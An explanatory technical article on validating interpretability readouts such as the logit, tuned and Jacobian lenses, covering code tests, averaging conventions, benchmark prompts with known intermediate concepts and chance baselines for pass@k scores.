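# Sanity checks for interpretability methods that read concepts from language models

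## What a concept readout is and what it claims

A concept readout takes an activation, a list of numbers from inside a language model, and returns words, labels or sentences that are supposed to describe what those numbers represent. Readouts belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They matter most when a model takes steps that don't appear in its text, as it may when it answers a question immediately. People who audit models for deception, or for awareness of being tested, want to see those steps.

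In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a readout called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce et al., 2026). Outside researchers rebuilt it on open models within weeks. Several reported what failed as well as what worked, which makes the J-lens a good case for studying how a readout can mislead its users.

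### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt, such as "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The language model turns each token into a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention blocks move information from one token position to another, and other blocks process each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector at each position, and later blocks read the sum. This running total is called the residual stream.

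At the first layer, the residual stream at "Sun" encodes little more than the identity of that token. By the last layer, the residual stream at "is" contains the information used to predict the next token. The model normalises (rescales) this final vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "red" has the highest probability.

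The obvious way to answer the prompt is to identify the planet, Mars, and then recall its color, although the word "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A question that requires chaining two or more facts is called a multihop question, and Mars is its intermediate, the concept the model must compute on the way to the answer. Neel Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why such a concept should be findable. Everything that one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so a model that works out "Mars" at one layer and uses it at a later one has to store it there. Many researchers also expect a concept to correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, so that adding more of a certain vector means more of the concept. A readout that works on this prompt should show "Mars" at some middle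 layer.

### Three lenses

The simplest way to look for it is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the residual-stream vector *h* of an intermediate layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. It takes almost no compute, but it assumes that a concept in the middle of the model already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains. This is roughly true in late layers, but the model arranges its information differently in earlier ones, and there the logit lens often returns gibberish.

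The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, tries to repair the mismatch by training. For each layer, it learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that is applied to the activation before the unembedding. The map is trained to make the resulting distribution over tokens match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the model's output well, but this is a drawback for someone looking for Mars, because the training rewards the map for producing "red" as early as possible.

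The J-lens also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding, but obtains it by measuring the model's response to small changes. Take the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, and change it by a tiny amount. The change runs through the remaining layers and shifts the late vectors at the same position and at every later one. For a small enough change the shift is proportional to it, and a table of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions: how far each number in the late vector moves per unit of change in each number of the early one. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over source positions *t*, over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

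$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The subscript ℓ marks the layer. Each layer has its own matrix, which needs to be computed only once per model. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Implementers must still choose some conventions, such as which late layer to treat as the final one.

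On one prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to output "Mars" with that prompt's particular use of Mars, which in the example is to make "red" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated texts, few of which involve the colors of planets, the particular use averages out, leaving the tendency of an activation to make the model output the word itself, now or later. Each row of *W_U J* belongs to one vocabulary token and gives a direction for it. Apart from the normalisation, the score for "Mars" is the inner product of the Mars row with the activation, which measures how far the activation points in that direction.

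The words "or later" matter too. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" while processing the token "Jordan", several words before the answer is needed and before the prompt mentions sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but likely to appear later, so a lens that covers later positions can detect it.

Nanda also gives a reason why derivatives should do better here than a fitted map. A map fitted to predict the final state from the current one learns everything that tends to follow, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. The derivative measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of the concept, too little to trigger the further computation that would turn Mars into red, so it stays closer to what the activation holds at that moment.

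Gurnee and colleagues apply all three lenses to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose depth they number from 0 to 100, on a multihop prompt where the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is red. The J-lens's top token is "color" in the lower middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below depth 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from depth 38 onwards, with "Mars" further down its list at some layers. They chose this prompt and five others to illustrate known weaknesses of the two older lenses, so the comparison shows how the lenses differ but doesn't measure how large the difference is. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a small example from outside Anthropic. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, in a 34-layer Gemma model,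 the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Even a faithful J-lens gives only a rough description. In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers its output is mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows the next word. It can name only what fits in a single token, so in a transcript about blackmail its top entries were the fragments "black" and "ext". The list also has no grammar, so it may include "Mars", "planet" and "red" without showing how they relate.

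### Probes, autoencoders and sentences

Other readouts start from labels, unlabelled activations or a second language model. A supervised probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations, for example from texts that are and are not about Mars. Each probe detects only the concept the researcher chose in advance. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016, according to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026).

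A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. Adding a few of these directions together approximately reconstructs any given activation. Training one takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to work out what each direction means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

Some readouts describe activations in sentences. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a new prompt that leads the model to put it into words, and LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. These methods can express relations and long phrases that a list of tokens cannot, but they can also produce fluent descriptions with no basis in the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that one way this can happen is that the describing model may reconstruct the original prompt from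 the activation and then infer a plausible answer from that prompt. The survey cites recent studies that found the problem severe and widespread.

### What "it works" can mean

Suppose a researcher runs a new J-lens on the planet prompt, sees "Mars" near the top and reports that the lens works. That report could mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of check.

It could mean that the code computes the stated quantity, so that the saved matrix is the average derivative. Seeing "Mars" is weak evidence for this, because a programmer who forgot to multiply by *J* would have built the logit lens and would still find Mars in the upper layers. The right check compares the code's output with something known independently: the logit lens when *J* is the identity, the measured effect of perturbing the network, or a trusted lens for the same model. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across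 training*, the notes to a set of lenses for an open model, describes four wrong attempts. All four returned plausible numbers, and the developer found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens.

A stronger claim is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that the readout reliably returns the right word when given activations from questions like this one. Correct code does not guarantee this. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure even though its implementation matched the logit lens exactly when *J* was the identity and agreed with the nudged network to within about one part in a million. To test decoding, a researcher needs many questions with known intermediates and measures pass@k, the share of questions for which the intermediate is among the readout's top *k* tokens. Trained readouts need an additional control,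 because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling. Barez and colleagues describe one from Hewitt and Liang, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from that of the real probe.

Most people who say that a readout works also mean that the decoded word is an intermediate step in the model's own computation. But "Mars" can reach the top of the list for other reasons. If the prompt had mentioned a Mars rover, the readout might just be repeating a word from the prompt. If the question had asked for the planet's name, "Mars" would be the answer, and a readout that only predicts the next word would do just as well. The tuned lens has this second weakness, and a worse one in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that up to about depth 33, its whole advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant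 vector it adds to every activation, whatever the input.

Common words also cause false hits. When the same researchers extended their approach to words of several tokens, a small set of words kept appearing near the top on transcripts where they had no evident relevance, so the researchers filtered them out. Careful wording of the test questions rules out echoes and forecasts, but catching common words requires a baseline, a simpler source of output that the readout has to beat, such as the same readout on unrelated prompts.

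The last and most demanding claim is that the model uses the concept. Activations can carry information that no later layer uses, so a researcher has to test this claim by changing the activation and observing the answer. An ablation removes the activation's component along the Mars direction. A swap exchanges the activation's components along two concept directions, such as Mars and Neptune. If the model uses the planet to reach its answer, it should then answer "blue".

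An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a concept can be decoded from a model even when the model's output doesn't depend on the decoded representation. They gave Claude passages in Spanish without naming the language, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates across various tasks. When the task was to name a famous author in the language of the passage, swapping the decoded concept from Spanish to French changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The difference between the two tasks was large, though the experiment used only eight passages.

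The J-lens still needs a causal test, even though it consists of derivatives, which measure causal effects. These derivatives are averages over other texts. They establish that a direction generally pushes the model towards a word, but the model may not have relied on that direction in answering this question. *J-Space* also states that an intervention is necessary to establish the causal role in a particular prompt.

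### Nanda's advice

Anthropic sent Nanda the paper in advance and asked him to review it. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia rebuilt the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced the core claims, though not every experiment. Nanda accepts that the method finds something real and expects it to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour. He also expects it to miss things and to produce many false positives, either because the method errs or because people misread it.

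In his review, Nanda recommends checking that a newly built J-lens performs well, and says he found the evaluations in the paper's appendix very helpful for this. The evaluations should suit the model's ability, so multihop questions should use facts the model can chain without first writing out its reasoning. He also recommends reading some of the results, "especially if it was made by a fairly autonomous coding agent" (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision).

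If a model cannot get to "red" without writing out its steps, it may never form "Mars" internally, and even a perfect lens would not find it. A low score on questions this hard could therefore reflect a broken lens or a weak model, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A good score can also hide problems. For instance, the same few frequent words may fill every list and happen to include some of the right answers. Reading twenty of the lists is enough to notice this.

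Coding agents make these concerns more pressing. Nanda says an agent built the J-lens "pretty well" from the paper alone, so many people will end up with one whose code they have never read closely. He adds that it is harder to be sure an agent has implemented the evaluations correctly than to get it to produce a lens. If the same agent wrote both, errors in the evaluations can hide errors in the lens.

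## Testing that the code computes the stated quantity

The code for a J-lens is short. *JLence*, which a developer wrote from a description of the method, handles Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters in a few hundred lines. Mistakes are still easy to miss, because a slightly wrong matrix usually returns sensible words. But a correct J-lens must satisfy several exact equations, whatever the model represents, so a programmer can check the code against them without judging whether "Mars" is a reasonable word to find.

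### The algorithm step by step

Storing every derivative that goes into a J-lens would take a huge amount of memory. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position. If the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, each pair has a table of almost 17 million derivatives. The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the average without storing these tables by using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass starts from a single number and gives its derivative with respect to every activation in the network.

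For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model forward and keep the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ for every layer ℓ and position *t*. Write $z_t$ for the vector at the target layer, the late layer whose response the lens measures.
2. Choose one coordinate *i* of the target vectors and add up its values at all positions. This gives a single number, $\sum_{t'} z_{t',i}$.
3. Run a backward pass from this number. For each layer and position, the pass returns the derivative of the sum with respect to $h_{\ell,t}$.
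4. Average these derivatives over the positions *t*. The result is row *i* of the prompt's matrix for layer ℓ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other coordinate.

The code then averages the matrices over all prompts. For one prompt of *S* tokens, the steps compute

$$J_\ell^{(\text{prompt})} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\;\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Step 2 sums over all positions, while the formula includes only positions from *t* onwards. The two agree because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions. Changing the vector at "Sun" cannot affect the vector at "planet", which comes earlier in the prompt, so the extra terms are zero. Each backward pass computes gradients for all the layers, so a model with 4,096-number vectors needs 4,096 passes per prompt, however many layers the lens covers. In practice, programmers run many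 passes in a batch.

### Two ambiguities in the paper

Someone who follows the paper carefully could still build several different lenses, partly because its descriptions of the target layer differ. The main text defines *J* as the derivative of the final layer. In the appendix, the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate layer, which leaves the last block out of the backward pass, but a comment in the pseudocode gives the final layer as the default. Gurnee and colleagues explain that including the last block sometimes adds noise to the readouts, possibly because that block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. In their tests, the penultimate target was slightly better at recovering intermediates.

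Published lenses differ in the same way. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection covering eight open models, uses the penultimate layer and describes this as faithful to the paper. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* and *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* both follow Anthropic's reference code and list the final block as the default. Two lenses for the same model may therefore disagree even if neither has a bug, so it helps to check their settings before comparing them.

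The averaging is ambiguous too. The formula in the main text takes an expectation over source positions and later target positions, which most readers would read as an average over all pairs, but the pseudocode sums over target positions and averages only over sources. The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's companion code, confirms that the sum is intended.

The target layer shows the difference most clearly. There, the source vector and the target vector at the same position are the same vector, so the derivative is the identity matrix *I*. Between different positions it is zero, because no block remains that could move information from one to the other. A sequence of *S* tokens has *S*(*S*+1)/2 pairs with *t′* ≥ *t*, and in *S* of them the two positions coincide. Averaging over the pairs gives

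$$J_{\text{target}} = \frac{S}{S(S+1)/2}\,I = \frac{2}{S+1}\,I$$

whereas the pseudocode gives (1/*S*) · *S* · *I* = *I*. For 128 tokens, the entries on the diagonal are about 0.0155 under pair-averaging and exactly 1 under summing. *JLence* averages over pairs, and its test suite finds exactly 2/(*S*+1) on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

At every other layer the two conventions also differ by the factor 2/(*S*+1). When all prompts have the same length, this is one constant for the whole matrix, and the lens returns the same words because the final normalisation rescales its input. The factor matters when a researcher adds a multiple of a J-lens vector to an activation. Unless the code first scales these vectors to a standard length, a strength that works under one convention is wrong by a factor of about 64 under the other. The factor also matters when prompts vary in length, since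 pair-averaging then gives short prompts more weight.

A programmer could also read the expectation as two nested averages, first over the later positions for each source and then over sources. This version divides each source position's terms by a different number, so it isn't a rescaling of the others and can return different words. Each diagonal entry at the target layer is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*S*)/*S*, or about 0.042 for 128 tokens. Printing one of these entries therefore shows which of the three versions the code computes.

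### Tests of the readout

The code that turns a vector into words needs its own tests. At the last layer the lens has nothing left to approximate, so applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the last residual-stream vector must give the model's own next-token scores. *JLence* runs this test on two Qwen and two Gemma models and finds a maximum difference of 0.0 between the two sets of scores on all four.

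The Gemma models show why the test is worth running. Their normalisation multiplies by one plus the stored weight, where other models multiply by the weight itself, so code carried over from another family would scale every coordinate wrongly. Gemma-2 also passes its scores through a function, 30·tanh(*x*/30), that keeps them between −30 and 30. Because this function preserves the order of the scores, code without it would list the correct top words but give them the wrong probabilities. Only comparing the numbers would find this error.

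Every lens returns the model's own output at the last layer, so a hit there is not evidence that the lens works. Ni and Zou (2026) therefore leave the last layer out of every range of layers on which they test their hypotheses in *Silent Dissent*. The paper uses the J-lens to study whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise behind their original answer.

The next test replaces *J* with the identity matrix and compares the result with the logit lens. In full precision, multiplying by the identity changes no digits, so the difference should be zero, as *JLence* and *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* both report. The test confirms that the J-lens code normalises and unembeds the same way as the logit lens code. The two will still agree if they contain the same mistake, so the comparison with the model's own scores has to come first.

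A test that sets *J* to the identity never uses the real *J*, so it cannot reveal anything about it. The test also misses a common bug in matrix code, which is multiplying by the transpose of *J* (with rows and columns exchanged) instead of *J* itself. This bug makes every real readout wrong, but the test still passes because the identity matrix is its own transpose.

### Tests of the derivative

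The quickest check on the matrix itself is whether *J* at the target layer is the identity, as it must be under the summing convention derived above. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* confirmed this to five decimal places on a Qwen model and on Olmo. A failure usually means that the program divides by the wrong number, or that it reads the source vector before a block and the target vector after it. If it reads both before the block, the whole lens shifts by one layer, but the test still passes. The test also can't detect errors in the choice of source positions or prompts, because any average of identity matrices is the identity.

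Another check tests whether the attention mask stops later positions from affecting earlier ones. The algorithm sums derivatives over all target positions and relies on the mask to make those before the source position contribute zero. If the mask is wrong, perhaps because prompts in a batch were padded to equal length, extra terms enter the sum without an error message. A programmer can start a backward pass from a single target position and check that the derivative is exactly zero at every later source position. The Olmo developer found no nonzero derivatives there. The developer also compared the backpropagation shortcut with a Jacobian computed by brute force, and the two agreed to within 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.

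A finite-difference test doesn't use backpropagation at all. Choose a direction *v*, move the activation a small distance ε along it and then the same distance the other way, and run the rest of the network each time. If *F* is the resulting target vector, then

$$J\,v \approx \frac{F(h+\varepsilon v)-F(h-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The test perturbs the actual network, so it catches both a transposed matrix and incorrectly computed gradients. This matters for *JLence* because it uses PyTorch, where some automatic Jacobian functions can return zeros without warning on Apple's graphics hardware. The relative errors in its test suite range from 0.5 to 2.1 percent.

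The step ε must be small enough that the network's response is proportional to it, but large enough that the difference between the two runs isn't mostly rounding error. For example, single-precision (float32) numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so if two values of that size differ by 0.01, rounding alone can change the difference by 10%.

Larger models tend to have larger activations, so they need larger steps. On Gemma-2-9b, the largest model that *JLence* covers, the error was 0.5 percent at a step of 0.1, 7 percent at 0.01 and 33 percent at 0.001. The default step of 0.01 had worked for the smaller models, but a developer who tried only that step on Gemma might have looked for a bug in correct code. Trying several steps helps distinguish numerical error from a real bug. As the step shrinks, rounding error grows and error from curvature falls, but a wrong matrix leaves a discrepancy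 at every step size.

Double precision (float64) is a cleaner solution where the hardware allows it. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* used it because activations in GPT-2's late layers are so large that the signal disappeared in single precision, and the error fell to 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Gemma-2-9b takes up about 34 gigabytes in single precision and would need twice that in double precision, which is more than the Mac's 64. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* fitted its lens in bf16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A finite-difference test at that precision would measure mostly rounding error, so it should run on a higher-precision copy of the model.

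In *JLence*, the step size affects some results as well as the test. For several experiments, the code estimates *J* times the activation by finite differences, averaged over the corpus, instead of computing the full matrix. In those experiments, a badly chosen step would change the words the lens returns.

### Four wrong attempts on Olmo 3

All of these tests compare a program with itself or with the model it runs on, so they cannot show whether the programmer chose the intended layer or positions. Mistakes of this kind caused the four wrong attempts that the Olmo developer caught by comparison with a published lens.

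One mistake came from misreading "layer ℓ". In the reference code, it means the residual stream leaving block ℓ, but the developer had captured the stream entering that block, one block too early. The resulting matrix still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Neighbouring layers have similar matrices because each block adds only a little to the residual stream. The developer remarks that 0.96 looks more like noise than a bug.

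The code also targeted the wrong layer. It used the last layer, whereas the published lens uses the penultimate one (layer 30 in a model whose layers run from 0 to 31). The ambiguity in the paper caused this error.

Another mistake concerned which source positions to average over. The published lens skips the first four positions and the last one, but the pseudocode averages over all of them. No position follows the last one, so its sum has only one term, its effect on itself. This term is close to the identity and pulls the average towards the logit lens.

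The effect of skipping the first few positions seems to depend on the model. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement. In the failed replication on GPT-2 small, the J-lens's typical rank for the model's own next token in early layers improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. All three settings compute correct derivatives, so we can't choose between them by testing the derivatives.

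The remaining mistake was pooling all positions into one average, which gives long prompts more weight. The reference code averages within each prompt and then across prompts, so every prompt counts equally. The pseudocode shows this explicitly, so a closer reading would have been enough to avoid this one.

A finite-difference test would have passed all four versions if it had used the same settings, because each was the exact derivative of some quantity. Looking at a few readouts would probably not have helped either. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* reports that a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot produced "Italy" in the middle layers and "euro" at layer 27. That is encouraging, but a lens off by one layer would very likely show the same words. Those readouts also came from a pilot version fitted on 100 prompts, while the downloadable file is a later fit on 1,000,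 so a user would need to repeat the check on that file.

After the corrections, the Olmo developer's code reproduced the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 and a magnitude ratio of 0.9985 across twelve concept words. The developer used Qwen for this comparison because they knew of no published lens for Olmo 3. However, Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, has a placeholder page, *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, that lists one for the base model, so a direct comparison on Olmo may be possible if the settings match.

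Testing code on one model and then moving to another is generally sound, provided that the programmer repeats the readout tests on the new model, whose normalisation may differ. Ni and Zou also tested on one model before moving to another, but used a stricter comparison. They were studying the instruction-tuned Gemma, and Neuronpedia's lens was fitted on the base model, so they ported the reference code and fitted their own lens. On a model that both programs could run, the port matched the reference to 10⁻⁸. Running both programs on the same model and text removes any difference due to sampling, so a match this close leaves little room for an undetected difference in conventions.

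### Judging how close two lenses are

When the comparison is with a saved lens, the programmer has to decide what counts as a match. Cosine similarity is the obvious measure, but it makes unrelated lenses look alike. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, part of every activation passes straight through to the target. Under the summing convention, this pass-through contributes exactly the identity to *J*. Multiplying a probe direction *v* by the transpose of *J*, which combines its rows, gives

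$$J^{\top}v = v + (J-I)^{\top}v$$

Only the second term depends on what the network has learned. Suppose two lenses share only the pass-through. For a probe *v* of length 1, they return *v* + *a* and *v* + *b*, where *a* and *b* also have length 1 and are perpendicular to *v* and to each other. Both results have length √2 and their inner product is 1, so the cosine between them is 0.5.

The Olmo developer observed almost this value. With 32 fixed random probes, the lens of a randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the lens of the fully trained model. Subtracting *v* before taking the cosine reduced this to 0.008. For a pair-averaged lens, the amount to subtract would be 2*v*/(*S*+1), so the correction also requires knowing which convention the lens uses.

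The final normalisation can distort a comparison in another way, because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the unembedding, and these gains may be very unequal. *An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished analysis of Gemma-4-31B, found that some directions shrink about 30 times more than others at this step. Without the gain, a few directions seemed to account for almost all of the matrix's effect, but steering the model along them did very little. A cosine computed on *J* alone might also depend mostly on coordinates that hardly affect the words. Including the gain and the unembedding in the comparison avoids this.

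Two correct lenses will differ if they are fitted on different texts. To measure this, the Olmo developer fitted two lenses to the same model, on two sets of 25 prompts with no overlap, and obtained a similarity of 0.987. This is the noise floor, because a smaller difference between two lenses could come from the choice of prompts alone. Over 1,814 steps late in training, when the model had more or less converged, similarity fell to 0.9735, about twice as far below 1 as the noise floor. The 0.96 from the off-by-one error looks suspicious against this floor, but the comparison is rough because the floor was measured on Olmo and the 0.96 comes from a match with a Qwen lens.

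Sampling noise matters less when the lens is only used to read words. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens when fitted on just ten prompts, and that more data improved it modestly. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens. A lens fitted on 25 prompts may be good enough to find "Mars" but too noisy to track small changes over training.

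### A correct matrix can still read badly

The GPT-2 replication passed its code tests almost perfectly, but its J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, which the J-lens isn't designed to predict. Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's output. But the J-lens also did worse in the replication at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, where its average over later positions should have helped. The tests make a coding error unlikely, but they don't show whether GPT-2 lacks the kind of representation that the lens is meant to detect or the method fails to detect it in this model. *JLence* also passed its tests on every model, but only some of its interventions on those models had the effects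 that Anthropic reported.

A lens can also give better readouts when its derivatives are deliberately wrong. The R-lens uses the same procedure as the J-lens but treats certain quantities, such as the scaling factor in each normalisation, as constants during the backward pass. This changes the gradients but not the model's activations, so an R-lens would fail a finite-difference test. But *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that it recovered more known intermediates than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each of two types. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with a variant that ignores changes in the attention pattern. Removing a concept's direction computed this way sometimes affected the output more than removing the direction computed with the exact derivative. Both results came from testing the lenses on prompts with known intermediates,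 which is the only way to find out whether a more accurate matrix also gives a better readout.

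## Building test prompts whose hidden step is known

When a model answers an ordinary prompt, nobody knows which concepts it used along the way, so there is nothing to check a readout against. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore uses prompts that should be hard for a model to complete without one particular concept. The appendix describes six sets of these prompts, and a lens scores well on a set if it finds most of the expected concepts.

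### The six sets

The table gives one item of each kind. The arithmetic item uses an example from *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, and the others are made up.

| Set | Prompt | Intermediate | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars | red |
| Association | She laid the flowers by the headstone and wept | grief | a period |
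| Multilingual | Le contraire de « petit » est « | big | grand |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) * 2 = | seven | 14 |
| Poetry | He polished his boots till the leather was bright, | night | a new line |
| Typo | The children played in the gadren | garden | until |

In the poetry item, the model has to choose a rhyme before it starts the second line. In the typo item, it has to recognise a misspelled word from the fragments the tokenizer splits it into.

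The experimenter has to specify the intermediate step before running the lens. The lens returns a list of words for each layer, and someone who reads sixty lists of ten words afterwards will nearly always find a word that seems to fit.

The intermediate must be neither in the prompt nor the next token, so that a readout can't score by repeating the input or predicting the output. A short program can check both conditions, and it is worth running even on published items. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) evaluated a language model trained to write text whose activations match a given direction, and dropped a multihop item because its prompt contained the target.

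Gurnee and colleagues also chose only single-token intermediates. The J-lens can't return words of more than one token, so missing one wouldn't be evidence about the quality of the matrix.

Finally, each item specifies one token position for applying the lens. Otherwise an experimenter could search the whole prompt and report the best position, which would make lucky hits much more likely.

These conditions fit some sets better than others. In the multilingual item, the string "big" is absent from the answer, but "grand" expresses the same concept. Finding "big" therefore suggests that the model represents the concept in a form close to English, but it is weaker evidence of a separate step than finding "Mars". Nanda also worries that English tokens may have larger unembedding vectors, which would make their scores vary more and put them in the top *k* more often. He still thinks the paper's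 evidence as a whole favours English as the model's default.

The poetry set also meets the conditions only partly. If the model plans "night", it will write it a few words later, so the word is absent only from the next token, which suits a lens that averages over later positions. The intermediate is also harder to know in advance, because a line ending in "bright" could lead to "night", "light" or "sight". If the model plans "light" and the answer key has only "night", a lens that correctly reads "light" fails the item.

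### From ranked words to a score

A token's rank at a layer is its position when the vocabulary is sorted by lens score, with the highest score ranked 1. Gurnee and colleagues count an intermediate as recovered at *k* if its rank is *k* or better in at least one layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered at *k*.

Another common summary is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank. Ranks of 1, 2, 10 and 1,000 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.001)/4, or about 0.40. The measure depends almost entirely on the first few places. If an item improves from rank 1,000 to rank 20, its reciprocal rank rises by only about 0.05, although a person reading the top of the list might now notice the word.

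Pass@*k* at a single value of *k* also ignores how far the intermediate falls below the cutoff. At *k* = 10, rank 11 and rank 100,000 both count as failures. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute pass@*k* for a range of values, plot it against log *k*, and take the area under the curve, normalised so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

Suppose a lens has a pass@k of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at *k* = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. These values of *k* are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, so they divide the area into three strips of equal width. Taking the height of each strip as the average of its two ends gives

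$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.2+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.7}{2}+\frac{0.7+0.9}{2}\right)=\frac{0.35+0.60+0.80}{3}\approx 0.58$$

The contribution of a single intermediate is easy to work out. If its best rank is *r* and the curve runs up to *k* = *K*, pass@k for that intermediate jumps from 0 to 1 at *k* = *r*. The area is then

$$1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

or zero if *r* is greater than *K*. With *K* = 1,000, rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 2/3 and rank 100 scores 1/3. Every tenfold improvement in rank is worth the same amount, so the measure rewards progress all the way down the list.

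The score also depends on *K*. If the curve in the example stopped at *k* = 100, only the first two strips would remain and the area would be 0.475, even though the readouts are the same. Wang and Reid (2026) stop at 100 in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They ran all six sets on Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a recurrent state instead of attention. Their areas can be compared with each other, but not with areas from a study that uses a different range.

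### How often a random readout would pass

Counting a hit at any layer gives the lens many chances. If a readout orders a vocabulary of *V* tokens at random, the intermediate lands in the top *k* at one layer with probability *k*/*V*. For *L* layers, treated as independent, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{V}\right)^{L}$$

The table applies this formula to a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Accepting any of four words multiplies the number of chances in the second-to-last row, and searching 20 positions does so in the last row.

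| What counts as a hit | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, one layer | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| One word, any of 60 layers | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| Any of four words, any of 60 layers | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |
| One word, any of 60 layers and 20 positions | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |

At *k* = 10, few items pass by chance if the experimenter checks only one word at one position. At *k* = 1,000, a third of the items would pass with a random readout. Chance affects the area under the curve less because the area also covers small values of *k*. For one word and 60 layers, a random readout has an area of about 0.05 if the curve runs to *k* = 1,000, and about 0.01 if it stops at 100.

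Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the layers are not independent and the 33 percent is pessimistic. If all 60 returned the same list, the chance of a hit at *k* = 1,000 would drop back to 0.7 percent. However, the formula treats all words alike, while real readouts return some common words far more often than others, which makes lucky hits on those words more likely.

The number of layers examined also matters. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, which gives a chance rate of 15 percent at *k* = 1,000. A replication that reads every layer of a 60-layer model has more chances per item than the original, and its pass@k may be higher for that reason alone.

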